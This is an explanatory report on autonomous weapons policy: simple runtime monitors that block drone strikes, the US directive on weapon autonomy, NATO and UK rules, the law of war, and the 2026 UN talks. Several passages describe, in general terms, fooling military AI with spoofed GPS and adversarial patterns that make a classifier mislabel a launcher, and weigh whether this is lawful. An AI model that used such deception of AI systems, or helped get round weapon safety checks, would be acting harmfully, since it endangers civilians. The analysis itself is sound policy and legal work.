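A neural network is too complicated to check for every possible input, so engineers can put a much simpler program, called a monitor, between it and the weapon's firing circuit. The monitor blocks any engagement the network proposes unless every condition on a short list is met. The US Air Force uses a related idea in its F-16 fighters, where an automatic system takes control from the pilot shortly before the aircraft would hit the ground.

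A monitor for an attack drone might require that:

- the target lies inside the approved area, with a margin for position error
- the time since the operator's last clear view is within the limit
- two independent sources agree on the drone's position
- the no-strike list has returned a current result for the whole area of uncertainty
- the classifier has not flagged the picture as unfamiliar

The monitor should treat missing data as a failed condition. It should be able to block an engagement but not start one, so that a fault in the monitor cannot cause an engagement. It needs to run separately from the learned software, with a physical break in the firing circuit, because otherwise a crash or error in the main computer could disable both.

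The monitor's logic is small enough to verify completely. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and engineers can check that exactly one of them permits firing. Nobody can check an image classifier this way, because there are 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible 10,000-pixel images with 256 brightness levels per pixel.

The proof does not show that the inputs are true. Suppose the approved area has a radius of 500 metres and the monitor requires a margin of three times the estimated position error. If the drone has lost GPS and estimates its error at 100 metres, it may attack only within 200 metres of the centre. If a spoofed receiver reports an error of three metres, the permitted radius is 491 metres, and the monitor correctly applies that limit to a false position. This is why the second source of position matters so much.

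Some navigation software can already detect when its own output is unreliable. *Flight-Ready Precise and Robust Carrier-Phase GNSS Navigation Software for Distributed Space Systems* (2025) describes spacecraft software that keeps a running count of unusual prediction errors, giving older errors less weight. When the count is too high, the software issues a "navigation incapability" flag. In one fault, the navigation filter recovered by itself after one orbit. A drone with 20 minutes of battery cannot wait that long, but its monitor could use the same kind of flag to block an attack.

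Each added condition also stops some valid attacks. If ten independent conditions each wrongly block 1% of valid attacks, the monitor blocks about 9.6% of them (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Designers should therefore choose a few conditions that cover different errors. None of the studies above tested a complete monitor of this kind on a weapon, so it is unknown how often one would wrongly permit a strike under jamming and deception.

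## What do military rules and the law of war require?

Engineers can build a monitor that blocks an attack, but governments and commanders decide which conditions it must enforce. Some of these conditions come from internal policies, which a defence ministry can change or waive. Others come from the law of war, which binds armed forces regardless of their own policies, although states have not all accepted the same treaties.

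### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense directive of January 2023 requires enough testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to give "sufficient confidence" that they will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapons must also complete engagements within a time and an area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Under a separate clause, the military services must design AI weapons to withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing.

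In the earlier example, a drone loses its link 15 seconds from a parked launcher. If the commander has set a limit of 20 seconds, the directive lets it continue. If the launcher drives off and the drone now needs 40 seconds, it has to stop, because it can't finish in time or get instructions from the operator.

Under this clause, losing the link stops an attack only if the weapon would also break one of its other limits. The directive leaves those limits to the commander, so a commander who allows two hours instead of 20 seconds could comply while using a drone that hunts for targets without contact for that long.

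The clause also relies on the weapon's own data. A spoofed drone that wrongly calculates that it is inside the approved area will not detect a breach, so only the clause on spoofing offers any protection. That clause sets no maximum error or failure rate. The directive describes minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, but does not define those levels.

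Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the first approval no longer covers them. Under a strict reading of this requirement, a weapon could need a new review because of a new kind of spoofer. In a war like Ukraine's, where countermeasures change quickly, officials would probably read it loosely.

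Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by missiles or other equipment. Air defences like the Patriot will usually fall into one of these groups, even though they account for some of the best-documented misidentifications. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Weapons that are exempt or receive a waiver must still undergo testing and a separate legal review.

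The directive applies only to weapons, so it did not cover Maven's part in the strike at Minab, because Maven is targeting software.

### What happened to the rule on lost links

The 2012 version of the directive required semi-autonomous weapons for uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. They could still continue to a target the operator had selected.

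The 2023 version drops that rule, so accounts that treat it as current are out of date. The new text mentions degraded communications only once, in a list of possible causes of failure.

The directive's definitions keep part of the old rule. A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A drone programmed to look for a new target after losing its link does not fit that definition, because it has an autonomous mode. The directive requires senior approval for weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, unless another exemption applies, so developers cannot avoid the review by calling such a drone semi-autonomous.

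The practical change is smaller than it first appears. In 2012 the rule was in the paragraph on weapons that could skip senior review, so it never completely banned drones that search for new targets. Developers could ask for approval of such a drone as an autonomous weapon, as they can now.

However, the 2023 text drops the explicit design requirement. Under the 2012 text, a tester could ask for proof that a drone would not switch targets if its link was cut. The 2023 definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon is *intended* to do, so a drone still counts as semi-autonomous if its target lock slips to a neighbouring lorry after the link fails. The general duty to minimise unintended engagements still covers that error, but a specific rule is easier to test and less likely to be overlooked.

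By contrast, the time and area clause became stronger. The 2012 text covered only the time an engagement took, and the 2023 text added the geographic area. This is an improvement for weapons that drift or follow a vehicle into a town.

### A policy under revision

The targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April 2026 goes further towards autonomy than the directive. According to the Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans currently initiate actions. The doctrine also says that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

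The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing present practice, while the doctrine's passage on full autonomy concerns the future, so the two are consistent. Because the document has not been released, outsiders cannot check what it requires of a weapon that is being jammed.

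No new directive seems to have been published by early December, about three months after the 90-day deadline in the presidential memorandum of June 2026. The 2023 directive is therefore probably still in force, although the Pentagon could have replaced it without publishing the replacement.

The Pentagon is reorganising how it buys and uses these weapons through Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo that the project's leaders issued on 30 November. They want to send President Trump their choice of commander by 7 January and have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027. They also plan to consult Congress on giving the command powers like those of a military service,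 including over acquisition. The memo states that the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary law.

According to Vincent, the one-page memo sets deadlines for staffing and authority but none for safety rules. As a combatant command, the new headquarters would have to follow the directive when it used autonomous weapons. But the detailed duties to design and test those weapons fall on the military services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies. The headquarters would not be on that list even if it bought its own drones, so a revised directive should name it. Otherwise it might be unclear who has to show that those drones can withstand spoofing.

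### Britain and NATO

Britain's published policy is less specific. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. If a commander relies on supervision, losing the link ends the human involvement that made the weapon acceptable. A weapon with preset limits can keep operating without a link, but whether that is acceptable depends on how narrow the limits are.

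NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. One of them, governability, calls for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A deactivation command will not reach a drone whose receiver is jammed, so designers would have to equip the drone to disengage or shut down on its own.

NATO's airworthiness standard for larger fixed-wing drones, STANAG 4671, requires a strategy for handling a lost control link. It covers flight safety, while other rules govern the choice of targets. It also excludes small attack drones, which lose their links most often.

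### Doubt, precautions and the duty to cancel

The most detailed law on mistaken targets is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 50, if there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must consider that person a civilian. Article 52 has a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that the object is not making an effective contribution to military action.

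The treaty sets no numerical threshold for doubt, and governments disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption. When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that Article 50 applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. It added that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops.

These rules apply to the people who plan and decide on an attack, so a confidence score is only one thing they have to consider. In the earlier example of a district with few launchers, about 15% of alerts were correct. An alert alone in that district would leave doubt on any reading of the treaty, even if the software reported 90% confidence. A commander who knows that the software is overconfident in snow also has to take that into account.

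Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military. They must also take all feasible care to choose weapons and methods that avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

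A lost link makes it hard to apply the duty to cancel an attack. Britain declared in 1998 that this duty extends only to people with the authority and "practical possibility" to cancel. Jamming that cuts the link to a drone may leave nobody able to do so, and on the British reading the operator then does not break the rule by failing to stop the attack. But a planner who expects jamming knows beforehand that nobody will be able to call off the attack, and has to consider this when choosing the weapon, the area and the time of day.

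Many lawful weapons, including ordinary artillery shells, cannot be recalled. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, at a place somebody has chosen. A drone that searches for 20 minutes gives civilians much more time to arrive, and its software chooses where the explosion happens. A drone with only 15 seconds left to fly to a marked launcher is more like a shell.

More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Britain, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel, Iran and Türkiye are not, so the treaty did not govern the strike at Minab. Customary law, which binds states through general practice that they accept as law, still applied. Most lawyers regard the duties to verify targets and take precautions as customary, but they agree less about whether the presumption in cases of doubt is.

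The United States long denied that this presumption was customary law. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This comes close to the treaty's rule, but the Pentagon can change the manual on its own.

### Can an army lawfully deceive an AI?

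The law of war mostly permits deceiving an enemy's AI. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I permits ruses of war and gives camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. A wooden decoy launcher is a lawful ruse whether it deceives a pilot or a neural network. The same generally applies to a pattern that hides a bomber from a classifier and to false GPS signals that lead an enemy drone away from a base.

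The same article prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. A force commits perfidy if it leads an enemy to believe that the law protects someone or something, and intends to betray that trust. For example, an armed drone might broadcast an airliner's identity so that an air defence system lets it through, then kill the system's crew.

If the defence system is automatic, the deception may not have fooled any person. On a narrow reading, this means there is no perfidy, because software cannot trust anyone. On a broader reading, the deceived enemy is the armed force that programmed its system to spare airliners. The broader reading is more convincing, because otherwise a force that programmed its system to respect a legal protection would not itself be protected against enemies who abuse it. No court appears to have decided the question.

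Deception that only hides a target is harder to classify. Suppose a pattern makes a classifier label a launcher as an ambulance. If the crew only want to avoid an attack, they have probably not committed perfidy, because the deception does not kill, injure or capture anyone. Article 38 separately forbids misuse of the red cross emblem, even for hiding. But the pattern may look like coloured noise to a person and contain no emblem, so it might escape both prohibitions. It would still endanger real ambulances, because the enemy would learn to distrust the ambulance label.

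### Who answers for a strike that deception causes?

Suppose an attacker sends a drone towards a port, and the defender's spoofing diverts it into an apartment block. The defender may lawfully protect the port, but Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. The defender should therefore push drones out to sea rather than towards the town if it can do both equally easily.

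If the defender deliberately steers the drone into the apartment block, however, it is arguably using the enemy's weapon to attack civilians itself, which would be a war crime. Proving this would be difficult. Officials have not even agreed whether interference explains every stray drone in the Baltic states, and a diversion alone does not show what the spoofer's operator intended.

The attacker can still be responsible if somebody deceived its weapon. If it knew that the port had spoofers and sent a drone that relied entirely on civil GPS, a court could find that it had failed to take feasible precautions. Criminal guilt requires more than that failure. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attack on them was intentional, and a commander who expected to hit the port did not intend to hit the apartments. Other tribunals have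 accepted recklessness as enough in some cases.

States can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Article 91 makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, but can require it to pay compensation only for violations. If the attacker took every feasible precaution and the defender only tried to protect its port with due care, civilians could die without anyone having broken the law.

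### The UN text of September 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In September 2026 a group of government experts adopted a non-binding set of elements for a possible agreement.

The text characterises a lethal autonomous weapon by what it can do. According to a United Nations transcript made by speech recognition, the chair explained that a system's purpose or primary function does not matter. He added that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people behind the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A system still counts as autonomous if its software chooses objects within a general class of targets.

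The American directive similarly distinguishes a formation from a class, but defines semi-autonomous weapons by what they are intended to do. This difference matters for a drone that normally attacks marked targets but could also find its own. Under the UN text, its classification depends on that capability, even if its makers regard it as semi-autonomous.

States made major changes during the final week. The table compares the outcome with the expert group's earlier draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025).

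| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Outcome of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law | States "shall refrain" from this, with narrow exceptions | Paragraph removed |
| Design and development | The rules apply to design, development and use | References to design and development removed |
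| Law that the human role must serve | International law, especially humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Reference removed |

The new word order in the first row could weaken the text, because "human" no longer clearly describes "control". Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to link "human" to both terms. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

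In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September session, the chair explained why the paragraph on manufacture and transfer was removed. Some governments considered "shall" to be treaty language, while "should" risked weakening their existing duties. He suggested that the matter could return in later negotiations. Austria regretted the deletion but kept working towards consensus.

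Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes the dilution to "certain states", including Russia and the United States. It reports that the final version also lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. None of these words appears in the December draft, so negotiators must have added them during 2026 and later removed them. The loss matters particularly for electronic warfare, because jamming and spoofing can make an otherwise reliable weapon unpredictable.

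Even the December draft had no clause on jamming, spoofing or lost communications. It did call for limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. It also required that a weapon could be deactivated in time "and/or" could destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The "or" is a weakness under jamming, because a remote off switch would satisfy the draft but fail when the link is lost. An onboard timer would still work.

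Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the text's references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. It also said that accepting the word "must" did not mean accepting the rules as customary law. Other governments could take the same view, so the text's legal effect is small for now.

### What followed in November

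The CCW's parties then held a conference in Geneva in November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, but the proposal did not reach consensus. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

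The parties reached a compromise on 21 November, after procedural objections from Russia forced several meetings to be cancelled, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). An expert group now has two years to develop an instrument. It can recommend making the instrument a binding protocol, but the parties have not committed to one, News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the compromise a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. Any party can still block such an agreement in 2028.

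### Binding limits or existing law?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and that restricts the rest. It regretted the November outcome and pointed to a UN General Assembly committee resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations. Human Rights Watch argues that weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention raise legal, ethical, accountability and security concerns. It considers the September text a sufficient basis for a treaty despite its weaknesses.

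A ban on unpredictable weapons would be directly relevant to jamming and deception. A drone that can search on its own but can't reliably detect a false position might be banned, even if it performs well in good conditions. "Unpredictable" would be hard to define, because any weapon can behave unexpectedly if an enemy finds a new way to interfere with it.

Opponents of a treaty reply that the law of war already applies to every weapon. *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, describes the American view that humans remain responsible for compliance, whatever technology they use. The United States has opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control". A practical argument for this position is that a crew defending a ship against missiles needs a different kind of control from an operator choosing which vehicles to attack in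 a town.

Russia took a stronger position at a September preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and claimed, without offering evidence, that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm of war. He also wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control, which would leave other states little basis for objecting if that control were weak.

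Internal review has an advantage over a public treaty because reviewers can use secret data about an enemy's jammers and a weapon's faults, and can update their requirements quickly. The American directive requires weapons to work despite enemy countermeasures and to withstand spoofing, while the UN's December draft contains no such requirement. A treaty on autonomous weapons would also have done little at Minab, where people approved the target and the duty to verify it already applied.

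But internal limits like the directive's are easy to change. The Pentagon dropped its explicit rule on lost links without needing any other government's consent, and it is now rewriting the policy again. It has also cut the staff of the office that oversees weapons testing. If outsiders cannot see the new rules or the test results, they have to trust the Pentagon, even though it wants the weapons.

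States can leave a treaty, but less easily than a defence ministry can drop an internal rule. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines because of the threat from Russia, and they had to do so openly, with six months' notice. A ministry can waive or replace its own rule in a day. That is a strong argument for putting at least a few limits into a treaty, such as a ban on searching for new targets in populated areas after a communications link fails. Detailed requirements for sensors and testing would still fit better in national rules, which can change as quickly as jamming methods do.
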